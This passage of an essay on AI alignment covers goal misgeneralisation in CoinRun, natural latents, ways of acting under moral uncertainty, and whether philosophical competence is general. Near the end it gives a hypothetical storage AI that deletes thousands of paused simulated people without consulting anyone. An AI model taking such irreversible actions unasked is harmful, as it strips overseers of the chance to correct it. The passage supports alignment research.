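| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 points better than random rightward moves. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while ACE went back for the coin. Unlike ACE, the standard agent had no practice on the new levels. Practice might explain some of ACE's advantage, but probably not most of it, because practice alone wouldn't teach an agent to turn round. *CoinRun*'s subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for an agent that missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The company also measured its own product, and outsiders couldn't check how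 it worked because the algorithm was secret. Fortune (2023) connected the result with a 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a crosswalk. According to Fortune, Uber had trained the software only on pedestrians in crosswalks.

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a method under the same name for cases where two features always agree in the labelled data. They say that the correct generalisation in such cases is "fundamentally underspecified", so a system could not identify it from those labels alone, however good it was at learning. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means "out of distribution") found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data, and DivDis's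 trouble at low mix rates looks like an example.

### Whether different minds form the same concepts

Translating a goal would be easier if the AI's new picture of the world still contained something close to what people care about. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The philosophy paper *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) explains why, using Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. If an AI has no concept of injury or harm, nobody can give it that rule.

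Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when two learners are guaranteed to have a concept in common. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
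- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. Two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can measure it in either one. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one portion from the positions of those in the other.

If Alice's variable Λ meets both conditions, and Bob's variable explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, then anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Alice's. This is because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable has to include it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and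 also from X₂ alone.

The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, and knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

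This means de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent can still recover the temperature from its quantum model, even if the model doesn't include atoms, as long as it makes the same predictions about the portions of gas and explains what those portions have in common.

But many things have no natural latent. A die's bias is a natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls but not for two single rolls, because one roll reveals very little about the bias. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, but in a real ontological crisis, the new theory often changes some of the predictions.

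The theorem helps less with the woman and the copying machine. Her two copies share every memory from before the scan, and if they never meet, their later lives might be nearly independent given that shared past. The shared past would then be roughly a natural latent, and an AI with very different ideas could recognise it. But she still would not know whether the shared past is what she wants to preserve when she says she wants to live.

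There is good evidence that concepts converge in ordinary cases. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already picked out most of the things a word could mean. They also cite the apparently human concepts found inside neural networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different networks largely develop the same internal representations. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about people. A few examples or a short description are enough to teach someone the word "avocado", because the learner can fill in the rest from shared experience.

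However, human babies have similar brains, and many neural networks learn from data that people produced, so their agreement is weak evidence about an AI that develops its own physics. A learner also only has to get the boundary of "avocado" close enough for practical purposes, whereas philosophical disputes tend to be about cases near the boundary. Two people who agree about every ordinary person can still disagree about a copy of one. The argument for alien concepts also has gaps, because it explains what would follow if an AI lacked the concept of harm, but a system that has read billions of human sentences about harm seems unlikely to lack it altogether.

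### Problems where nobody knows the answer

The CoinRun agent could ask which image showed success because a person knew the answer, but nobody could answer the equivalent question for the woman deciding whether to use the machine. In the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that most examples of ontological crises have a fairly obvious resolution, and offers one they couldn't resolve.

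Physics has had a real case of this. Newton had one concept of mass, but relativity has two that could replace it: rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and relativistic mass, which grows as an object speeds up. Nobody could have measured the difference at everyday speeds, but at 87% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two Newton was referring to. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass because it is more convenient, and they lose nothing by this because both conventions lead to the same predictions about experiments. But if the woman chose a definition of "same person" for convenience, she could die as a result.

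Dai thinks some crises may have no good resolution. He says people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of translating their values, and there may not be one for a picture of the world that evolution put together piecemeal. A commenter thought the problem was closer to having too many translations, since many would still have the robot collecting coins in the house it was built for. These views are compatible, because many translations could fit every familiar case even if there is no principled way to choose one.

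Some values perhaps shouldn't survive a change in our picture of the world. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that people are shaping AI systems to be like humans, and that these systems may therefore keep a narrow sense of self they don't need. Translating the human fear of death perfectly into an AI with a thousand copies might be a mistake.

So these tests exercise only part of what a philosopher does. The useful part is finding cases that separate features that normally go together. A smiling face with SAD written across it separates the expression from the written word, much as Gettier's story about Smith separates knowledge from justified true belief. An AI that could find such cases in its own values and show them to people before it acted would prevent some serious mistakes. But it has to consider the right candidates, and Armstrong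 and Gorman's experiments had only two, both of which the designers had put there. The woman's case has at least three, and a philosopher could easily suggest more.

One general lesson from this work might be that the way to handle a concept that stops fitting is to list the features that used to agree, find a case that separates them, and ask what the concept was for. There is some evidence that the first two steps carry over to new problems, since Aligned AI went from sorting pictures to playing a game. But the company chose both problems, and both had known answers. Nobody has shown that the method resolves a conceptual problem whose answer wasn't already known. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, August 2026) still proposed a small research team whose planned results included demonstrations on toy problems.

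Even with the right candidates, an AI may have to act when nobody can say which is correct. Cautious ACE averaged its two goals, which worked reasonably well because an agent can often get the coin on its way to the right. If the copying machine saves the woman's life under one candidate and kills her under another, the result of averaging them would depend entirely on how bad each candidate's mistake is by the other's standard.

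## Acting under moral uncertainty

Cautious ACE averaged two guesses about its goal. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend something similar for people who don't know which moral theory is right. In MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), *Moral Uncertainty*, an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to some theory. You multiply each theory's score for the option by your credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

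EC(*a*) = Σ C(*t*) × CW(*t*, *a*), summed over every theory *t*.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option *a* with the highest sum of C(*t*) × CW(*t*, *a*) across all the moral theories *t* you are considering. C(*t*) is your credence in theory *t*, and CW(*t*, *a*) is how choiceworthy *a* is if *t* is true.

In one of their cases, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. She is sure that welfare can be added together, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or not at all.

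| Susan's choice | If only the woman counts | If both count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, so Susan can be certain that it isn't the best option. It still seems sensible, because each alternative has an even chance of being much worse. MacAskill and colleagues compare her to a doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. If the perfect cure for each disease would kill a patient with the other, the doctor should give a drug that nearly cures both. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty.

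### The missing exchange rate

Susan's two theories measure the woman's welfare on the same scale, but many pairs of theories don't share a scale. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 in theory A, which scores option X at 10 and option Y at 8, and a credence of 0.3 in theory B, which scores X at 0 and Y at 10. Then X is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and Y is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6, so you should choose Y.

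If B's scores are divided by ten, X is still worth 7 but Y is worth only 5.9, so you should choose X. The division changes B's units but not the theory itself, like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Y is the better choice only if one of B's original points is worth more than about 0.47 of A's, and neither theory determines how much B's points are worth relative to A's.

The hospital staff with too few doses have the same problem. Suppose the patient aged twenty would live another 60 years, and the two aged eighty another 8 years each. If only the number of lives saved matters, saving the older pair is better by one life. If only the years saved matter, saving the younger patient is better by 44 years. Staff who find these views equally likely should save the younger patient if a life counts for less than 44 years. But neither view implies how many years a life is worth.

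### Ways to avoid the comparison

The simplest approach is to follow whichever theory you think most likely, which in the example means choosing X. But then your choice doesn't depend on how much is at stake under each theory. If you are 51% confident in a theory on which the choice is trivial, you will ignore a 49% chance of doing something terrible.

The rule also depends on how you count theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which you are 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, but your 90% is divided equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism is then your most probable theory, so under the rule you should act selfishly even when all ten versions forbid it. You could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. That solves the counting problem, but it would rule out splitting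 the drug in Susan's case, because neither of her theories permits it.

Variance normalisation rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, then averages them as before. The rescaling provides a statistical exchange rate in place of the missing one. In the example, A's scores for X and Y become 1 and −1, and B's become −1 and 1. The weighted average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for X and −0.4 for Y, whatever units B started in.

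With only two options, though, every theory that prefers one of them ends up assigning 1 to that option and −1 to the other. The option with more credence behind it then always wins, and the stakes again make no difference. Rescaling across many decisions at once can make the stakes count, but then someone has to choose which decisions to include.

Strangely, adding an option you would never take can also change which of the others you should choose. If we add an option Z that A scores at −100 and B scores at 0, Z comes last, but it stretches A's scale so much that A's preference for X over Y almost vanishes. Y now beats X by about 0.91 to 0.30.

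### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Bostrom (2009) described as a kind of metaphor. You imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and trade votes before they vote, and you do what the parliament decides.

If the largest party won every vote, it would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with small minorities. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

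Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is ordering dinner. She enjoys pork pie most and lentil curry least.

| Kira's credence | Moral view | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
| 30% | The welfare of vertebrates counts | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | The welfare of all animals counts | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is forbidden | Linguine or curry |

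Her most probable theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about how imaginary delegates would bargain, and ten of them might not have enough to offer the fifty who are happy with linguine.

The parliament doesn't need an exchange rate between theories. It also limits fanaticism, which is a problem for expected choiceworthiness. Under expected choiceworthiness, even a tiny credence in the view that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could determine most of what you do, because the stakes on that view are so high. In the parliament, that view would have very few delegates, however much they cared.

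A parliament can also choose compromises that expected choiceworthiness never recommends. Suppose two theories score one option at 10 and 1, another at 1 and 10, and a third at 5 and 5. Whatever weights you give the theories, one of the first two options averages at least 5.5, so the third never has the highest average. Delegates might well agree on the third option anyway. It is less clear that they should, since someone willing to take risks for a better average would call it a mistake.

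The main drawback of the parliamentary approach is inconsistency. With three equally probable theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Parliaments that consider one decision at a time can therefore make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. A single parliament that planned your whole life would avoid this, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Most of the rules of debate are also unwritten, and Newberry and Ord admit that completing them may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

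MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness where moral theories can be compared, and using ideas from voting theory where they can't. This is reasonable, but it requires deciding which theories are comparable, and philosophers disagree about that too.

### Training agents to follow these rules

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman 2020) was an early attempt to build such rules into AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If moral theories share a scale, programmers can add up their scores, weighted by credence, and use the total as the reward. Ecoffet and Lehman studied what to do when the theories don't share a scale.

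They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counted all harm, and a rule-based theory counted only harm that the agent caused.

Their first method, Nash voting, represents each theory with a player. Every player gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and each vote is weighted by the theory's credence. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track, because neither player had reason to save votes. When each game contained two trolley problems, with the second one's stakes unknown, the players learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first.

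Another version offered a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits *n* people | −*n* | 0 |

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, because whichever side had more credence could get its favourite outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, based on variance normalisation, often diverted it when the credences were close. This method also responded to the number of people at risk, because it set each theory's scale using all the situations the agent encountered.

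But the second method had the expected trouble with bad options. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever recommend, the agent became more likely to do nothing about the trolley. Nash voting didn't have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that no method can avoid every such defect, because of Arrow's theorem about voting.

The experiments show that programmers can turn these rules into working code, and that faults philosophers found in theory also appear in trained agents. The experiments are much weaker evidence about moral competence, because Ecoffet and Lehman supplied the two theories, every score and the credences, so the agents only had to learn how to combine them. An agent outside a grid world would also have to recognise a lie or an injury before it could score one. Ecoffet and Lehman left it to future work to build agents that revise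 their own credences or come up with new moral theories.

### Uncertainty about the rule itself

An AI could also be uncertain whether to use expected choiceworthiness or the parliament. It would then need a rule for handling that uncertainty, and could doubt that rule as well. Philosophers have three main replies to this regress.

The first is that it stops because thinkers are finite. MacAskill and colleagues point out that being able to doubt any particular level doesn't mean you can doubt all of them at once. They suggest going up the levels until you reach a rule you aren't uncertain about, and following that one. A rule you have never considered counts as one you aren't uncertain about. This gives people an answer, but an awkward one, because they may lose it by thinking a little harder. The problem is worse for an AI that can keep considering further levels long after a person would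 have given up.

The second reply is that the regress can converge. Suppose an act has an even chance of being worth 100 or nothing. One rule values it at the average, 50. A more cautious rule goes halfway from the average to the worst case, which gives 25. If you find the rules equally plausible, you can apply both of them to your uncertainty about which is right:

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
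|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 31.25 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 33.6 | 33.2 |

The gap between the two values shrinks by three quarters each time, and both approach 33⅓, so you can assign the act a value without deciding which rule is correct.

This works only if the rules use a common scale and allow compromise. Suppose you are 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in a rule that counts only the worst case. An act with a 99% chance of being worth 100, and otherwise worth nothing, starts at 99 under the averaging rule. At the next level it is worth 98.01, and it keeps losing 1% per level until it is worth almost nothing, so a rule you hardly believe ends up determining the act's value.

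The third reply is that some rule applies to you whatever you believe about it. Some philosophers think the true moral theory is such a rule. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Metanormative Regress* that, on this view, you ought to eat factory-farmed meat if doing so is in fact permissible and slightly better for you, even if you have compelling arguments that it is seriously wrong. This view doesn't help an AI that doesn't know which moral theory is true.

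Tarsney proposes to stop one level higher, at the enkratic principle, which roughly requires you to act in line with your beliefs about what you ought to do. He accepts that the principle would apply even to someone with good reasons to reject it. Philosophers have begun to raise the problem for AI in particular, and Pamela Robinson's *The AI-design regress* (2025) cites Tarsney's paper.

The regress also gives Dai's side an argument. Where to stop is a philosophical question that none of these rules settles. Engineers who build expected choiceworthiness into an AI have taken a position on it, perhaps without noticing. Someone who understood how philosophical reasoning works might be able to say which stopping points are reasonable.

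However, a theory of philosophical reasoning also has to start from some assumptions. MacAskill and colleagues note that even the advice to handle moral uncertainty however you like applies to people who reject that advice. So the regress is a better argument for giving an AI a rule it can revise than for waiting for the right theory of philosophical reasoning.

### Acting before the question is settled

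Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is arguably a general method, because it also works for uncertainty about decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is better by $979,000 according to EDT and worse by $1,000 according to CDT. If a dollar counts the same in both theories, the method recommends one box whenever your credence in EDT is above about 0.1%. Supporters of EDT and CDT can then make the same choice while disagreeing about which theory is right, much as halfers and thirders can agree on a price for Sleeping Beauty's ticket. But a supporter of CDT may well question whether such a small doubt should decide the choice, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

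The method can also estimate what an answer would be worth. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for a long time about humans and chimpanzees. If the letter settled the question, she could choose the best option under the correct theory and expect 75 units of welfare, compared with 73.5 from splitting the drug now. So the letter is worth up to 1.5 units to her. But she can't learn from the calculation what the letter would say or how her future self would reach the answer.

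The calculation also cannot supply a moral theory that nobody has thought of. Susan could set aside 5% of her credence for such theories, but she would have no scores to multiply it by.

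## Philosophical questions nobody has listed yet

People can't solve a philosophical problem that nobody has noticed, just as Susan can't score a moral theory that nobody has thought of. Comparing two lists of the problems an AI would face gives a rough idea of how much such lists leave out.

### Two lists

In 2019, Dai published *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, a list with nine headings, all from his own thinking about AI. He later said he had tried to include every philosophical problem he thought relevant to AI safety.

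The other list, from 2025, has eight headings. Its author imagines AIs that faithfully do what people intend, and asks which topics they need clear views on before they do anything irreversible. A topic qualifies if views about it affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake and no objective test clearly shows whose view is right. The main example is acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each expects the other to reason the same way.

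| Topic | Dai's list (2019) | The 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How to resolve the standard debates | What counts as a decision or a commitment |
| Metaphilosophy | What correct philosophical reasoning is, and how to specify it for an AI | Which kinds of reflection are progress, and which are manipulation or drift |
| Infinite worlds | Whether to care more about a universe that can do more computation | How to handle infinite amounts of value |
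| Benefits of AI | Whether everyone alive should get an equal share | – |
| Combining preferences | What two AIs should want after they merge | – |
| Philosophical progress | How new AI technologies will affect its speed | – |
| Metaethics | What safety proposals assume about the nature of morality | – |
| Rational belief | – | What beliefs need besides safety from Dutch books |
| Ontology | – | Whether physical things or mathematical structures are basic |
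| Self-location | – | Which rules for anthropic reasoning are reasonable |
| Uncertainty about norms | – | How to stop the regress of rules |
| Unawareness | – | How to value information about possibilities you haven't conceived of |

Some of these differences come from the lists' purposes. The 2025 list would ideally leave out anything that comes down to preferences, which may explain why it doesn't include how to share the benefits of AI. It is harder to explain why self-location and ontological crises are missing from Dai's list, since he had written about both of them years earlier.

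A reader of Dai's list replied with three topics that he said had almost no overlap with Dai's. He wanted philosophers to study what it means for a system to have goals, make a rigorous case that advanced AI is dangerous, and examine whether difficult thinking can be split into small tasks. Dai answered that he had planned to include something like the last topic but forgot. Another reader thought the list was already too long because philosophers had gone as far as they could with some of its questions, including what philosophy is.

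Comparing Dai's list with the 2025 list gives a very rough estimate of how many topics there are, including those on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If they mark 9 and later catch 8, of which 3 have marks, the pond holds about 9 × 8 ÷ 3 = 24 fish. The two lists have 9 and 8 headings, and about three headings on one have a counterpart on the other, so the same calculation suggests 24 topics, of which the lists name 14. The headings are somewhat arbitrary, and the 2025 list was written by someone who had read Dai, which probably increased the overlap and made the estimate too low. The method also can't count questions that nobody is yet able to ask, because they had no chance of getting onto either list.

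### The argument from unforeseen questions

The case against relying on a list has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technology and new ideas keep raising philosophical questions that nobody foresaw.
2. Some of these questions will affect important decisions before anyone recognises them.
3. An AI that is good at the listed problems won't necessarily be good at new ones.
4. So solving the listed problems can't replace a general ability to do philosophy.

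The first premise has some historical support. Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Philosophers began writing about the non-identity problem in the 1970s, and Derek Parfit named it in 1984. People were discussing acausal trade online by about 2010. A philosopher who made a careful list of open questions in 1950 would probably have missed all three.

The non-identity problem is also a good test of the second premise. Suppose a government chooses a cheap source of energy that will cause floods in 200 years. Its choice also changes where people live and whom they meet, so eventually nobody alive would have existed if it had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, and it is hard to say whom it has wronged. Governments had made such choices for centuries before anyone raised this problem.

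But missing the question may not have done much harm. Parfit concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the people who suffer would otherwise have existed, so a government that had never heard of the problem could still have made the right decision. Nobody seems to have been worse off for not knowing about Newcomb's problem in 1950, either. These examples show that lists go out of date, but they are much weaker evidence that this leads to disaster.

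In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests persuading decision makers that there are probably important safety problems they can't see. If they accept this, they should hesitate to build or release an AI even if the problems they can see look solved. A reader objected that the longer a problem goes without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be harmless. He asked for one example of a problem that had seemed esoteric and later acquired such a story. MIRI's worry that part of an agent might pursue its own goal is a reasonable candidate, since it started as an informal concern and AI companies now run experiments on it. His rule also gives no reason to think that questions nobody has asked are harmless, because nobody has looked for ways they could lead to catastrophe.

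The third premise depends on whether philosophical ability is one capacity or many.

### Endless problems

In *An Advent of Thought*, a series of notes about thinking and AI, Kaarel (2025) makes the stronger claim that no list could ever be nearly complete. He calls an endeavour infinite if there is always more progress to make, however much people have already made. He counts mathematics, writing novels and cooking mushroom pies as infinite, but not discovering special relativity.

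In the note *infinitude spreads*, he argues that one infinite endeavour makes others infinite:

- If an endeavour is infinite, so is the question of how to do it.
- If finishing one endeavour would let you easily finish another that is infinite, the first is infinite too. (He excludes cases where most of the first endeavour is something easy.)
- A large enough part of an infinite endeavour is infinite.

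If mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do mathematics. Knowing everything about how to think would include knowing how to do mathematics, so the question of how to think is infinite too. Language, concepts and probabilities are large parts of thinking, so the philosophical questions about them never end either. Kaarel still thinks philosophers make progress. He guesses that more than half of their progress has happened since 1700, though it is still a tiny fraction of what there is to find.

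The argument depends heavily on his definition of an infinite endeavour. He doesn't want pressing a button every day forever to count, so he considers a stricter version, in which people can't finish working out how to go about the task. Under that version, an infinite endeavour has no finite method by definition. He would then have to show that mathematics and philosophy meet the definition, and he offers little argument for this. He is at least 85% confident in most of his claims, but he worries that he is wrong about all of them.

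The value of solving a list of questions also depends on how quickly importance falls from one question to the next. Suppose we rank the infinitely many philosophical questions by importance, and each matters half as much as the one before. The top five then account for about 97% of the total importance. If the second question instead matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, the total is infinite and any finite list covers a negligible share. Kaarel means something like the second case. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but solving a list of questions is a much better plan in the first.

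Kaarel's argument would also count against replacing the list with a finished theory of philosophical reasoning. In *alignment is infinite*, he asks whether a "finite Grand Method" could handle new ways of thinking, and answers that any adequate method would have to keep developing. He doubts that a bright person in 1900 could have picked out the internet as something to prepare for, or that anyone before Euclid could have understood the axiomatic method without inventing it. People usually have to play with a new way of thinking before they understand it. If he is right, an AI needs an ability that can grow in ways its builders can't write down in advance.

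A commenter on *An Advent of Thought* accepted that there may be endless mathematics and endless strategies for doing it, but thought a short learning algorithm could find them all. The commenter argued that human genes build such an algorithm into the brain, and it seems to work. Nor does the algorithm have to be the best possible one. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, became far better than any human even though nobody found its ideal settings. Kaarel replied that people do mathematics with much more than evolution gives a newborn, so he doubted that a fixed algorithm explains most of their mathematical ability.

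The commenter's point seems right about mathematics and games. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of games and was trained on the result of each one. But a learner rarely gets such clear feedback on its answer to a new philosophical question.

### Wrong categories

A list could also fail because its questions are badly put. In *Ontological Cluelessness*, niplav (2025) suggests that humans may not yet have discovered the right basic categories for making sense of the cosmos. Weaker versions of this idea keep some concepts, such as knowledge, while the strongest might require abandoning even the concept of a concept.

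An engineer in 1780 could have listed good questions about caloric, such as whether it has weight and how much of it a block of ice contains. Physicists never answered the second question, because they stopped believing caloric existed. Some questions on today's lists might be dropped for the same reason. If "agent" turns out to be as poor a category as caloric, a perfect answer to what two merged agents should want would be useless.

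According to a commenter on *Ontological Cluelessness*, analytic metaphysicians mostly reject this view without saying so, though Nancy Cartwright and Brian Cantwell Smith hold views close to it. The view is hard to argue against because almost anything people observe is compatible with their having the wrong categories. For the same reason, it gives little guidance about what to do. It also doesn't favour either strategy, since an AI trained to do philosophy in general would start with human categories too.

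### What an incomplete list is good for

Supporters of lists can reply that an AI might learn from the listed problems how to handle others, as a student learns addition without seeing every possible sum. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers weigh intuitions about cases against general principles and revise both until they fit together, and compares this to the machine learning problem of handling inputs unlike the training data. On this view, Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty are useful practice in extending concepts to strange cases, whether or not an AI ever faces such cases.

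This is a good reason to make lists, but a list helps most if its problems resemble the missing ones, and they may not, because people list the problems they have noticed. Tests built from known problems could miss whole classes of question for the same reason. Adding problems from people with very different interests, such as the reader whose topics hardly overlapped with Dai's, would probably help more than adding ten more puzzles about prediction.

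Another reply is that new questions are often old ones recombined. Many Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and took an upright life as a sign of being chosen rather than a way to earn salvation. Someone who lived uprightly to get the sign was in much the same position as someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Acausal trade combines Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950. An AI that understood the older questions could look for new combinations before they caused trouble.

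But more than 300 years passed between Pascal's letters on expectation and Nozick's paper, although educated people knew about predestination the whole time. Having the ingredients wasn't enough. An AI could search combinations of ideas much faster, since 200 ideas give only 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The hard part would be recognising which combinations raise a real question. Some questions also need an ingredient that doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody could have asked what a copied program should believe before anyone had a clear idea of a program.

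### Stopping to ask

The most practical reply is that an AI doesn't need to have prepared for a question if it can wait when the question comes up. Suppose it is considering an irreversible act that has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing 500 worth of harm, depending on the answer to a new philosophical question. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. If people could find the answer within a year, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 95, then waiting and acting only if the answer is favourable is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 on average, more than twice as much.

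The calculation assumes that somebody finds the answer. A reader of Dai's list asked why two AIs that want to merge wouldn't combine their preferences however they liked. Dai replied that some safety plans have the AI ask its user about such things, so the user would need to know what to say. A more hopeful philosopher, who now works on AI safety, expected AI assistants to map out every position on a question, along with objections and replies, and leave the conclusion to people. Dai pointed out that such a map grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, the tenth level alone contains 59,049 arguments, and philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree.

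Instructions to wait can also contain philosophical mistakes. The 2025 list describes a hypothetical AI that commits itself to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" in terms of its current way of assigning probabilities. If the AI later concludes that this way of reasoning was wrong, the commitment still binds it. The author would rather have a commitment that allows for changes in the AI's standards, but doesn't know how to specify one.

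All of this assumes that the AI notices the question. Suppose an AI manages storage for a company that keeps paused simulations of people, and a manager tells it to cut costs. It finds thousands of exact duplicates and, as storage software routinely does, keeps one copy of each and deletes the rest. It has instructions to consult people about difficult moral questions, but it doesn't ask anyone, because it thinks it is doing routine maintenance and never considers whether two identical paused people are worth more than one.

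The company could tell the AI to ask more often. Suppose 10 decisions in every 1,000 contain an important but hidden philosophical question, and the AI spots 9 of them, misses one, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the ordinary cases. People would then get about 58 queries, only 9 of which matter, and they might start approving them without reading them.

A better rule might be to ask before doing anything irreversible, whether or not it looks philosophical. That would prevent many mistakes an AI doesn't understand, but probably not this one. The AI can make a new duplicate from the remaining file at any time, so deleting the others looks reversible. If each paused copy was a separate person, though, the new duplicate would be somebody else. The AI has to take a position on personal identity to judge whether the deletion is reversible, and it has done so without noticing. The company could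 have prevented this by forbidding the AI to delete any copy of a simulated person, but only if somebody had already thought of the problem.

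## Whether philosophical competence is one capacity or many skills

The AI that deleted the duplicates might well be able to write a good essay on whether each paused copy of a person matters. Practice on questions about copied people might teach it to notice them at work, but it's less clear that the same practice would make it better at judging whether fish suffer. There are three main views about how far the benefits of practice spread:

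- One capacity: skill at philosophy is general, so practice on one kind of problem improves performance on unrelated kinds.
- Many skills: practice on one kind of problem helps with that kind and its close relatives, but with little else.
- General intelligence: philosophy needs no special ability, so whatever makes a mind better at hard thinking also makes it better at philosophy.

Suppose an AI practises puzzles about self-location while a copy of it practises mathematics and programming for just as long. Both then answer questions about animal suffering, which neither has practised.

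| View | Result of practising self-location | Result of practising maths and programming |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity | Clear improvement | Less improvement |
| Many skills | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement |
| General intelligence | Some improvement | At least as much improvement |

If people who are good at ethics are usually good at metaphysics too, that isn't enough to show that philosophical competence is one capacity, because they may just be clever or enjoy both subjects. Improvement on Newcomb's problem after practice on Sleeping Beauty would also be weak evidence, since the two problems are mathematically connected.

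### One science among others

Timothy Williamson, who used to hold Oxford's chair of logic, thinks philosophy is a science like mathematics. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks philosophers study knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds rather than the word "bird". He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. When someone proposes a deep difference between philosophy and the sciences, he usually argues that the proposal misdescribes one of them or that the difference is minor.

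If he is right, an AI that can use the methods of the other sciences should also be able to use those of philosophy, because they largely overlap. Many copies of it could also work on small parts of a problem at once. The essay's author nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy, when people understand the methods of science much better.

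Williamson's view also gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. If philosophy differs from physics only as much as physics differs from mathematics, it can still differ a lot. An AI could be excellent at proving theorems and poor at running a chemistry laboratory, though both are scientific work. Some science has to be the last that AI masters, and it could be philosophy even if philosophy isn't exceptional.

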